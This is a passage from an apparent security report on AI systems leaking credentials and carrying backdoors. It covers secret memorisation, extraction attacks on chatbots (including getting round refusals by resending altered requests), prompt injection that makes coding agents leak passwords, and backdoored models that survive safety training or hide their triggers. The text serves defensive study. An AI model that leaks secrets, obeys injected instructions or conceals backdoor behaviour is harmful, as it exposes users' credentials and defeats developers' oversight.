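The first step is to use a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and gives them to authorised programs when needed. The company should also reject commits that contain recognisable keys, and scan finished bundles and container images as well as the source code. Before each training run, it can replace suspected secrets in the data with placeholders. False alarms matter less here than in alerts sent to a security team, because mistakenly replacing a few file hashes in a large corpus does little harm.

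As a further precaution for agents, a separate program can hold the keys and make requests on the model's behalf, so that the keys never enter the text the model reads. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* treats this design as an open research problem, particularly when agents can produce output through many channels.

Credential detection has to cover old versions of code, notebooks, tickets, chat and logs. The company also needs a working address where outsiders can report leaks. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the affected company or got no reply, and 58% of the emails sent by Demir's team bounced.

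After confirming a leak, a team should revoke the key. Teams often hesitate because the same key may be in build systems, container images and suppliers' settings, and revoking it could break all of them. If the key can publish software or read customer data, a short outage is usually better than leaving the key active. For a less powerful key, the team can switch its programs to a new one first, as long as it sets a deadline of a few hours for revoking the old one. After revoking a key, the team should try it to check that the service rejects it. That check could have exposed LiteLLM's mistake with its master key months before the October attack.

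The replacement credential should come from the secrets manager and have only the permissions it needs. If each program has its own key, the team can revoke a leaked key without breaking the other programs.

The team then has to check whether anyone used the old key. It should search the provider's access logs for the same warning signs as after a bad release, starting from the day the key became visible. If the key was public for 12 months and the logs go back only 90 days, a clean result covers about a quarter of the exposure. Revoking a key can't recover data that someone has already copied.

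As the last step, the team saves any evidence it needs and then removes the old key from code, tickets, logs and datasets. There may be more copies than the team expects. GitGuardian examined data that an earlier package attack, Shai-Hulud 2, had taken from 6,943 machines, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

### Limiting what a leaked key can do

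Even a careful company will probably leak a key eventually, so it should limit what each key can do and how long it lasts. Demir and colleagues checked what their 119 working GitHub tokens could reach. Together, the tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories, and twenty tokens could change build and release systems. One firmware developer told the team that a leaked token could only read public code, then checked and found it had full access.

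A key can also gain permissions after it is created. For years, Google told developers that the API keys used for services such as Maps were safe to publish. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon explains that an unrestricted Maps key could gain access to Gemini if a developer later turned on Gemini models in the same project. Anyone who copied the key from a web page could run up charges or read files the project had uploaded. Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in Common Crawl's November 2025 archive. Some may have been harmless when published, so an earlier scan could correctly have ignored them. Google began restricting the exposed keys after Leon reported them. Developers can avoid the problem by restricting each key to named services when they create it.

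A published key can cause harm even if its permissions are narrow. One company deliberately published an Amazon key that could only add data to a single stream, because it judged the alternative too expensive. It accepted that strangers could send junk data or increase its bill. That may be reasonable for website statistics, but if the company later trained a model on the stream, strangers could use the same key to poison the training data.

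Short-lived credentials address the years-long exposures that GitGuardian found. A token that expires after 15 minutes will almost certainly be useless by the time a crawl containing it becomes training data, even if nobody notices the leak. As with PyPI's short-lived publishing tokens, a short lifetime gives little protection against malware already running on the machine. The system that issues the tokens also needs protection, because a permanent master key for it would be another long-lived credential that could leak.

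## Measuring what secrets a model can reveal

If a key gets past these controls, the assistant can reveal it in two ways. The model may memorise a key in its training data and reproduce it when given the right prompt. The assistant can also copy a key into an answer from something it can read while running, such as its memory, a file or a tool's output. A company has to test for these separately, because a defence against one may not prevent the other.

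### What makes a model memorise a secret

The code around a random key gives no clue to its characters, so a model can predict the key reliably only by memorizing it. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) recorded the probability that StarCoder2, an open code model, gave each token as it completed Google API keys. The model's confidence was usually low for the first few tokens of a real key, but by the tenth token it was over 90% for all 100 keys. When the model invented a key, its confidence continued to vary widely.

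Earlier research summarised by Nie and colleagues found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt that matches the original text. In a small dataset, even a few copies can be enough for a model to memorise the text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a made-up social security number to the training data of a small translation model. One copy made the number 1,000 times more likely than chance, and with four copies the model memorised it completely.

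Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searched the output for exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. Such copies made up 0.77% of the output of a RedPajama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.44% for the 7-billion-parameter version. But size is a poor predictor of memorisation across model families, since the figure for GPT-Neo, with 6 billion parameters, was only 0.22%. Models trained on more text for their size also tended to memorise more.

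Models reproduce more memorised text when given longer prompts, so a test's result depends on what the tester already knows. Text is "discoverably" memorised if the model reproduces it when prompted with the text that came before it in the training data, usually 50 tokens. It is "extractably" memorised if someone without the training data can get the model to produce it. Many models discoverably memorise about 1% of their training data. A company can test its own model for discoverable memorisation because it has the training data, but the result doesn't show how much an outsider could extract.

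### Planting a test secret

*The Secret Sharer* introduced a measure called exposure, which can detect memorisation before a model outputs a secret. The developer creates a test secret, called a canary, by filling the gap in a phrase such as "the random number is ___" with a random value. The developer adds the canary to the training data, trains the model as usual, and then ranks the canary among all the values that could have filled the gap, from most to least likely under the model.

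exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values. If it ranks first among them, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits. If it ranks in the middle, at 500 million, its exposure is 29.9 − 28.9, or about 1 bit, which is typical of a number the model had never seen. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

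Carlini and colleagues planted one such number in a 5-megabyte collection of news articles and trained a small model on it. The model assigned the planted number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But an ordinary user might never have seen the planted number, because it began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0. An attacker who could see the model's probabilities could find it by extending the most likely partial numbers, which took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

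In further tests, this search always succeeded when the exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The exposures can exceed 29.9 because the researchers estimated them from a fitted curve.

API keys have too many possible values to rank them all. A Google key has 35 variable characters with 64 possibilities each, which gives 2²¹⁰ candidates and a maximum exposure of 210 bits. The developer can instead compare the canary with a random sample of alternatives. If 1,000 of a million alternatives are at least as likely as the canary, its exposure is about 10 bits. A sample that size can't measure exposure much above 20 bits, so the developer has to estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sample.

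A canary can also score well by luck. A canary the model has never seen has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 10 bits, so if a company plants 20 canaries and the model memorises none of them, there is only about a 2% chance that any will reach that score. Ten bits is therefore good evidence of memorisation, although an attacker looking for a nine-digit number with that score would still need about a million guesses.

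Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. A canary that appeared once in a billion training sequences was not measurably memorized, and 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to 10. The method also worked on secrets that nobody had planted. When the researchers trained small models on emails from the energy company Enron, they could extract three of the ten social security and credit card numbers they tested.

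These models were tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) adds random codes to fine-tuning examples, then checks whether the model outputs each code and measures its exposure. Exposure can show slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the code. The paper warns that the values depend on the set of candidates. A score of 29 bits is almost the maximum for a nine-digit number, but a Google key with the same score would still be far from extractable.

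The company behind the coding assistant could plant fake keys in its pretraining data, some once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The results would give it a rough idea of how many copies of a real key its filters can miss before the model is likely to reveal it. The company should also measure how often the model writes each key. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes measures based on the expected number of queries needed to recover a text. If a model writes a key in one answer out of 10,000, a test with 100 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, but an attacker with a modest budget would probably succeed.

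### Training text recovered from chatbots

In 2023, ChatGPT seemed to reveal little of its training data, as Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.02% of its output was copied text when they used ordinary prompts. But asking it to repeat a single word over and over could make it drop its conversational style and produce random web text, some of it memorised, which raised the rate of copied text about 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training text, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of public data. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. The attack also recovered random identifiers, including an exact bitcoin address, so the model had memorised strings as arbitrary as a key.

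The attack worked only on that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. In a follow-up experiment, they gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest texts it had revealed. It completed the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases, even though it had memorised all the texts. A company that relied on this standard test would have badly underestimated the problem, because the chatbot's post-training had hidden the text without removing it.

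Newer chatbots have the same weakness. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team sent many slightly altered requests until one worked. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%, stopping after the first chapter.

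Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. A famous book is also much easier to memorise than a key, because it is written in ordinary language and probably appears on many websites. The study is good evidence that refusals don't remove memorised text, but it provides little evidence of how many keys these models have memorised.

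Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that it did not reproduce before. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), when given a plot summary of a book, the standard version of GPT-4o wrote new text that fitted the plot. After fine-tuning, it reproduced long passages of the book word for word. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore needs to repeat its memorisation tests on a fine-tuned copy.

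This was deliberate fine-tuning by people who controlled the whole process, so it doesn't show that an attacker could get the same effect by adding a few poisoned examples. But poisoning can make a model leak information in its context. One of Zhang's pretraining attacks made models repeat their prompts, and *SilentCall* trained an agent to send out its user's credentials.

### Keys that look real, are real or still work

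A model trained on thousands of API keys can easily generate a convincing fake. A count of leaked keys therefore means little unless the researchers checked whether each key existed and whether it still worked.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), an early test of commercial code assistants, removed keys from public code files and asked the assistants to fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 strings that looked like valid keys. The researchers found 200 of them (7.4%) on GitHub. Only two worked, and both were example keys that their owners had deliberately published in documentation.

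Nie and colleagues tested five open models on 1,200 public files. They cut off each file after the first few characters of a key and steered the models towards tokens resembling those in real keys. This produced 2,684 plausible keys, of which 1,076 (40%) were real. They counted a key as real if the service accepted it or if it appeared on GitHub and wasn't a usage example, so the total doesn't show how many still worked. The largest group was Stripe test keys, which developers use to try out the payment service without moving money.

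The most recent test, in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), needs only a model's written answers, not its probabilities. The researchers send the model variations of standard code for calling a service and keep any answers that contain a correctly formatted key. They then train a local model to imitate those answers and search it for more keys without querying the original again.

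To measure how well this works, they fine-tuned three open models on 100 known keys from each of five services. On average, their method recovered 35 to 49 of each 100 keys, compared with 28 to 44 from taking the model's most likely answer. Most of the leakage therefore needed no special technique. Only 2% to 24% of the plausible keys were real, depending on the service, so most were invented even though the models had just been trained on real ones.

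The team also recovered six keys from systems in public use: three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. All six appeared on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the team didn't try to use them.

| Study | Models | Plausible keys | Real keys | Known to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* | GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 2, both public examples |
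| Nie and colleagues | Five open code models | 2,684 | 1,076 | Not counted separately |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three systems in public use | Not given | 6 | Not tested |

Nobody could guess a whole key by chance, so a match on GitHub is strong evidence that the model had seen it. But the six keys were chosen as representative examples, with no count of the attempts they took, so we can't calculate a leakage rate from them. Zhao and colleagues also don't mention ruling out documentation examples, which a model is especially likely to memorise because programmers copy them into many projects. All three systems are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

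Confirming keys by searching GitHub has a more basic problem, which is that an attacker can run the same search and doesn't need the model to find those keys. The model adds more danger when the owner has deleted a key without revoking it, or when the key came from private data, but a search of public code would usually count such a key as invented. The developer can check more reliably because it can compare the model's output with its own training data.

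### When a running agent gives a secret away

Exposure isn't much use for testing secrets that a running assistant can read. A language model can easily copy a string from its prompt, so a test needs to measure whether an attacker can get it to do so.

Suppose the coding assistant can open a project's files, one of which contains a cloud password. An attacker submits a bug report with hidden instructions to look for passwords and include them in the reply. When the programmer asks the assistant to fix the bug, the assistant reads the report, opens the file and posts the password in a public comment. The prompt injection works only because the assistant can read the password, follows instructions in the report and can send text out.

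Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that some chat programs automatically load outside content mentioned in an answer. The request for an image, for example, can carry a secret to the attacker's server without anyone clicking a link.

In the Nx attack of August 2025, attackers used coding assistants to look for secrets, but the assistants got their instructions from malware on the machine rather than from a document they were reading.

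Hidden Context Exposure is eighth on OWASP's 2026 list. It replaces an older entry about system prompts, the standing instructions that applications give their models, and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else the model reads but the user doesn't see. OWASP's advice, as quoted by Invicti, is to assume that people can discover this material and that its contents "should not be considered a secret". Telling the model never to reveal a password is therefore not enough. A leak of only general instructions may do little harm, but even a list of tools can help an attacker plan a better injection.

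To test an agent, a company can put fake credentials wherever the agent might find real ones, give it hostile documents and check everything it sends out. If the agent leaks nothing in 300 attempts, the true leak rate for attacks like those could still be as high as about 1%. A real attacker can also keep rewording an attack until it works. The fake credentials are worth leaving in place after the test, because any later attempt to use one reveals a leak.

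### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Memorised secrets | Secrets a running system can read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Helps with repeated text | No effect | Can miss the same key in different files |
| Removal before training | Strong for every key it finds | No effect | Misses unfamiliar formats |
| Differentially private training | Strong for rare secrets | No effect | Slower training and a less accurate model |
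| Output filters | Partial | Partial | Attackers can disguise the secret |
| Keeping credentials out of reach | No effect | Strong | The agent can still misuse its access |

Deduplication should help, since repetition increases memorisation, but the evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues compared ordinary Pythia models with versions trained on deduplicated data. At the larger model size, copied text made up 0.55% of the ordinary version's output and 0.60% of the deduplicated version's. One possible reason is that the deduplicated models went through their smaller dataset more times. Removing duplicate documents also doesn't remove a key that appears in thousands of otherwise different files, so a company has to count the copies of each suspected key across the whole dataset.

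Removing secrets before training is the most direct defence, because a model can't memorise a key that isn't in its training data. Developers need to do it only once for each dataset, and the protection lasts even if someone downloads the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend it but warn that no filter will catch every format or typing error. They also trained two models on separate halves of the data and removed sentences on which the models disagreed, but this also missed some secrets.

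Differentially private training limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of models that training might produce. The training method is differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.65, adding one record can make any outcome at most 1.9 times as likely, apart from δ. To achieve this, the developer caps how far each example can move the weights in a training step, then adds random noise to hide any single example's effect.

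In *The Secret Sharer*, a canary's exposure fell from 31 after ordinary training to 1.1, about the same as chance, after differentially private training with ε at 0.65. But the model's test loss, its average error in predicting new text, rose by 44%. With much less noise, the loss rose by about 8% and the exposure was still only 2.8, even though ε was too large for the formal guarantee to mean anything. Training took 10 to 100 times as long. The slowdown and higher loss were measured on a very small model in 2018, so they may not apply to current systems. Anything close to a tenfold slowdown would rule the method out for most pretraining, but a company fine-tuning on customers' emails might accept it.

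The guarantee also gets weaker when a secret is repeated. If a key appears in ten records, the limit of 1.9 becomes roughly 1.9¹⁰, or about 665. For the key that Leon found 57,029 times in one web archive, the limit would be meaningless. A company that uses private training still has to remove repeated keys before training.

Changes to training that take less compute don't replace differential privacy. Carlini and colleagues tried two standard methods for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely, and neither prevented them from extracting a canary planted in that data. Quantising the weights to 8 bits didn't help either, so a smaller version of a model isn't necessarily safer.

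An output filter checks each answer for anything that looks like a key. It takes little compute and can catch accidental leaks of both kinds. But it can miss ordinary passwords, and an attacker may get the model to spell a key backwards or spread it over several answers. It also blocks harmless examples, which would annoy programmers using a coding assistant. The filter protects only the hosted service, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter and see its probabilities, which makes extraction easier. A company that plans to release its weights should therefore put most of its effort into cleaning the data.

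For a running agent, the best protection is to let a separate program hold the keys. An injected instruction might still make the agent send that program a request to delete a database, so the program needs its own rules about which requests to accept. For instance, it could let an agent that only fixes bugs propose a code change but not publish one.

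## Testing a model for backdoors and removing them

A tester looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor how the model will respond to it, whereas a company testing for memorised secrets knows what to look for because it has the training data.

Ordinary evaluation misses backdoors because a backdoored model handles ordinary requests normally, as Hu's poisoned agents did. Asking more questions helps very little, because a 32,000-token vocabulary allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a billion attempts would cover a negligible fraction of them.

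A tester may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different words could sometimes set off the backdoor too, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Trying inexact triggers may help less with backdoors planted early in pretraining, since Souly's models mostly stopped reacting to similar but incorrect triggers after more clean training.

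### Ways of looking for a backdoor

| Test | Access needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural search | Permission to send prompts | Some prompts come close to the trigger, and the bad behaviour is recognisable |
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights | The trigger or the attacker's output is short and fixed |
| Weight analysis | The weights, plus similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Backdoors leave a common statistical pattern |
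| Activation analysis | The model's internal activity as it reads text | The trigger appears in the text it reads |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Both sets of weights | The earlier model is clean |

Behavioural search means sending varied prompts and looking for strange answers. It's the only one of these tests that anyone can run on a hosted chatbot. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes trying it in a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, which had planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. An automated assistant sent the models a wide range of prompts, but zxsimon lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

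A company is more likely to find a backdoor if it guesses which triggers would be useful to an attacker. The stronger trigger in Hu's experiment was a company's name in a file path. The makers of the coding assistant could test it with their own name, their largest customers' names and future dates. This takes little effort, but it can't find a trigger that the testers haven't thought of.

Trigger reconstruction searches for text that sharply changes a model's behaviour. This is easier for image models, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result gets closer to the attacker's goal, but it can't adjust a word slightly. Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Even with the advantage of knowing what the backdoor did, they succeeded only with toy backdoors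 and failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach is to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning and tests it on five kinds of backdoor. The tester has to be able to train the model, so this doesn't work through an ordinary chat service.

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. A program calculates statistics about the weights, such as their average and spread in each layer, and a classifier learns which patterns distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The method is fast, but the classifier needs examples of both kinds of model to learn from. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found that it works best on small models and much less well on large ones, where the backdoor's effect on the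 statistics is too small to stand out.

Activation analysis examines the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt. A simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to detect from these numbers when a backdoor is active. Researchers often score such detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, even when the probes were built from examples unrelated to the trigger.

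That result is of limited use for checking a model before release, because the probe detects the backdoor only when it activates. Someone still has to supply a prompt containing the trigger. Probes make more sense as monitors on a running system, where an attacker eventually has to send the trigger. But a monitor that detects the trigger may not be able to stop the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language in response to a trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of them had no control over the switch.

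If the company has the model from before fine-tuning, it can compare the two versions and focus on what changed. Reese and colleagues found backdoors significantly easier to detect when all the models came from one known source model, because detectors could look for oddities in how each model differed from the source. This approach suits a company that receives a fine-tuned version of a public model from a contractor. But if the public model already contained the backdoor, both versions have it and the comparison won't reveal it.

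### What TrojAI tested

Reese's report is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and ran competitions to see which research teams could identify the backdoored ones. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents.

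The design was stricter than in most academic work. Teams received some models to practise on, then submitted their detectors as sealed programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these on hidden models, with no internet access and no team members present, so teams couldn't adjust a detector to get the right answer on a particular model.

Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful method. The best team in each round scored an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds, and 0.92 to 0.95 on models trained for several older language tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. One method scored only 0.71 at finding backdoors in a network traffic classifier.

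Large language models were added late and made up only 194 of the 19,264 models. In the first round, two teams used trigger reconstruction or related methods and scored a perfect 1.00, but on only 12 test models. If six of those were backdoored, random guessing would have had a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six above the clean ones, so the detectors were clearly picking up a real signal. But a handful of clean models is too few to tell whether a detector raises false alarms 1% of the time or 10%.

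These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each one linked an exact phrase to an exact response, and once a model produced the first word of the trigger, it often completed the rest. One of the winning methods, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the attacker's response and checks whether the model then predicts a particular continuation with unusually high probability. BAIT works without finding the trigger, but only if the response is the same every time.

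Four detectors with perfect scores did worse on another 12 language models, whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's score only slightly, by less than 0.05. The drop on language models is a serious weakness because an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

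For a later round, the test team planted subtler behaviour. The backdoored models answered the question correctly, then advertised an invented product, with wording that varied from answer to answer. This round isn't among the 17 that the report lists as ones where trigger reconstruction worked acceptably.

Methods built for images needed substantial reworking for language models, and weight statistics became less informative as models grew. Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of a particular round, such as the learning rate used to train its models. Reese and colleagues call traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. Their own perfect scores suggest this claim is too strong, but those scores came from simple backdoors in models with only about 7 billion parameters.

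False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean image model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, so a patch of grass can act like a trigger even though nobody inserted a backdoor. The report calls such accidental triggers natural trojans. Finding one is useful because an attacker could exploit it, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

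Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built their scanner for the situation of a company that has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its past. It needs the weights but doesn't train or alter the model. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned examples, trigger included.
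2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts, scores the effect and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is an average over several prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model tends to process the trigger separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and falls when the backdoor forces a particular answer. Agreement measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ. The candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

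They tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (87.8%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. BAIT, which had scored well in TrojAI, caught between 43% and 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, depending on the model family.

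This is a good result for a method that starts with so little information, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, so the evaluation is closer to one test repeated many times than to a test of 41 different attacks. Half of the fine-tuning examples also contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. A backdoor planted with 250 documents in a huge web corpus might leave much less to find.

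*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The full scanner might have done better, since the test used short outputs and a single setting. However, a program can't find an obsessive tone by looking for repeated text.

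The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim also needs some qualification. In step 4, the researchers used one check for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and they weighted the score differently for the two tasks. A tester would have to add a suitable check for another aim, such as stealing credentials.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it can miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner hasn't been tested on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

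### What an alarm or a clean result means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real scanner or hub. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

- 100 are backdoored, and the scanner flags 90 of them.
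- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 999 of them.

The scanner flags 1,089 models in total, and only 90 of those are backdoored:

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

A company that publicly accused every flagged publisher would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Still, an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 8%, which is enough to justify a closer look. If a second test had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, about 89% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. Running the same scanner twice wouldn't achieve this, since it would probably repeat its mistakes.

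The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. If a company has good reason to suspect a supplier and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10, about 91% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories that Düzgün scanned would produce more than 30,000 false alarms.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms in a test on 13 clean models, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Testers would need to scan roughly 300 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

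Nobody knows what share of models is backdoored either. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers aren't appearing in the wild, and that testing models from public repositories with TrojAI's detectors revealed no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Given how those detectors performed on language models, this is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. It also concerns backdoors in the weights, not the tampered chat templates that Düzgün later found.

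In the illustration, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. That reduction applies only to backdoors the scanner catches 90% of the time. If the scanner can't detect triggers based on meaning, a clean result doesn't change the chance that the model has a backdoor with such a trigger.

A tester can therefore say that, in one exact version of the model, a particular method found no backdoor of the kinds it has been shown to detect, but not that the model has no backdoor. Testers can check the scanner by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model. If the scanner misses it, a clean result on the original is very little evidence that the original has no backdoor.

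### Removing a backdoor

Much of the pessimism about removal comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt stated one year and insecure code when it stated the next. They then applied the usual safety training of the time: training on example answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. As Reese and colleagues summarise it, the backdoors could survive all three, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

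Those experiments showed that a company can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, but they didn't show that removal is impossible. Later results are more varied. Clean preference training almost eliminated Sanderson's backdoor, while further clean pretraining weakened Souly's backdoor only slowly. The outcome probably depends on whether the clean training happens to discourage the planted behaviour.

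Removing a backdoor is much easier once the tester has found the trigger. The company can train the model to behave normally when the trigger is present, then check that the bad behaviour has stopped. It should also test similar phrases and unrelated words, since text other than the planted trigger may also activate the backdoor.

If the trigger is unknown, the company can try methods that target backdoors in general. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour, then trains it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Selective amnesia, a method developed under TrojAI, retrains a model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then teaches it the normal task again from a small set of clean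 examples. This is practical for a classifier with one task, but restoring everything a general assistant has learned would be much harder.

TrojAI's removal contest shows how difficult this is for language models. Its main measure, fidelity, combines two aims:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of the model's ability kept

A method scores 0.45 if it halves the attack success rate and keeps 90% of the model's ability. One method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. It was trained on 288 other image classifiers, half of them backdoored, and corrected the model's internal activity on suspicious images.

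In a snapshot of the language model leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and its backdoors still worked about 66% of the time after treatment. Another team got the rate down to about 41%, but only by damaging its models so badly that they scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing. Newer methods may do better, but Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved.

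The more dependable option is to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model trained on the poisoned data, and repeat the training without that data. The earlier weights can't contain the backdoor because the model hadn't yet learned it. The company needs provenance records to identify the poisoned data and a log of the training order to work out when the model trained on it. If the company misses any of the poisoned data, the new model may learn the same backdoor.

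Reverting to a checkpoint from before the poisoning requires fairly little retraining if the poison was only in the fine-tuning data. If an attacker scattered it through the pretraining corpus, the last clean checkpoint could be from near the start of training. A company that downloaded the model may have no earlier checkpoint, and would then have to wait for its supplier to provide a clean version or choose a different model.

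### Why a key is easier to replace than a model

A service can revoke a leaked API key by changing one record, which disables every copy. Replacing the key takes minutes if the company knows which programs use it.

Training spreads what a model learns across many weights, so a backdoor has no single record that a company can change. To remove it, the company has to alter or retrain the model. The weights that produce the backdoor may also help with ordinary tasks, so the company then has to test the model for damage to its abilities as well as for the backdoor. Repeating pretraining can take weeks or months.

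A company that hosts its own model can still act quickly by switching users back to an older model that it trusts. Users lose the newer model's improvements, but the company gains time to investigate. Switching back doesn't help people who have downloaded the poisoned weights. The company can publish a warning and the poisoned file's hash, but each of those people has to replace their own copy.

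## Deciding how high the three risks should rank

OWASP's list ranks sensitive information disclosure, which includes leaked credentials, second and poisoning fifth. Ranking risks only by how hard the damage is to repair would put a backdoored model well above a leaked key. OWASP has no legal authority, but Respan notes that auditors and business customers treat its lists as a baseline, so the order probably affects where companies spend their security budgets.

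### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions entirely on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project built classifiers to sort the records, and that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail for this. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

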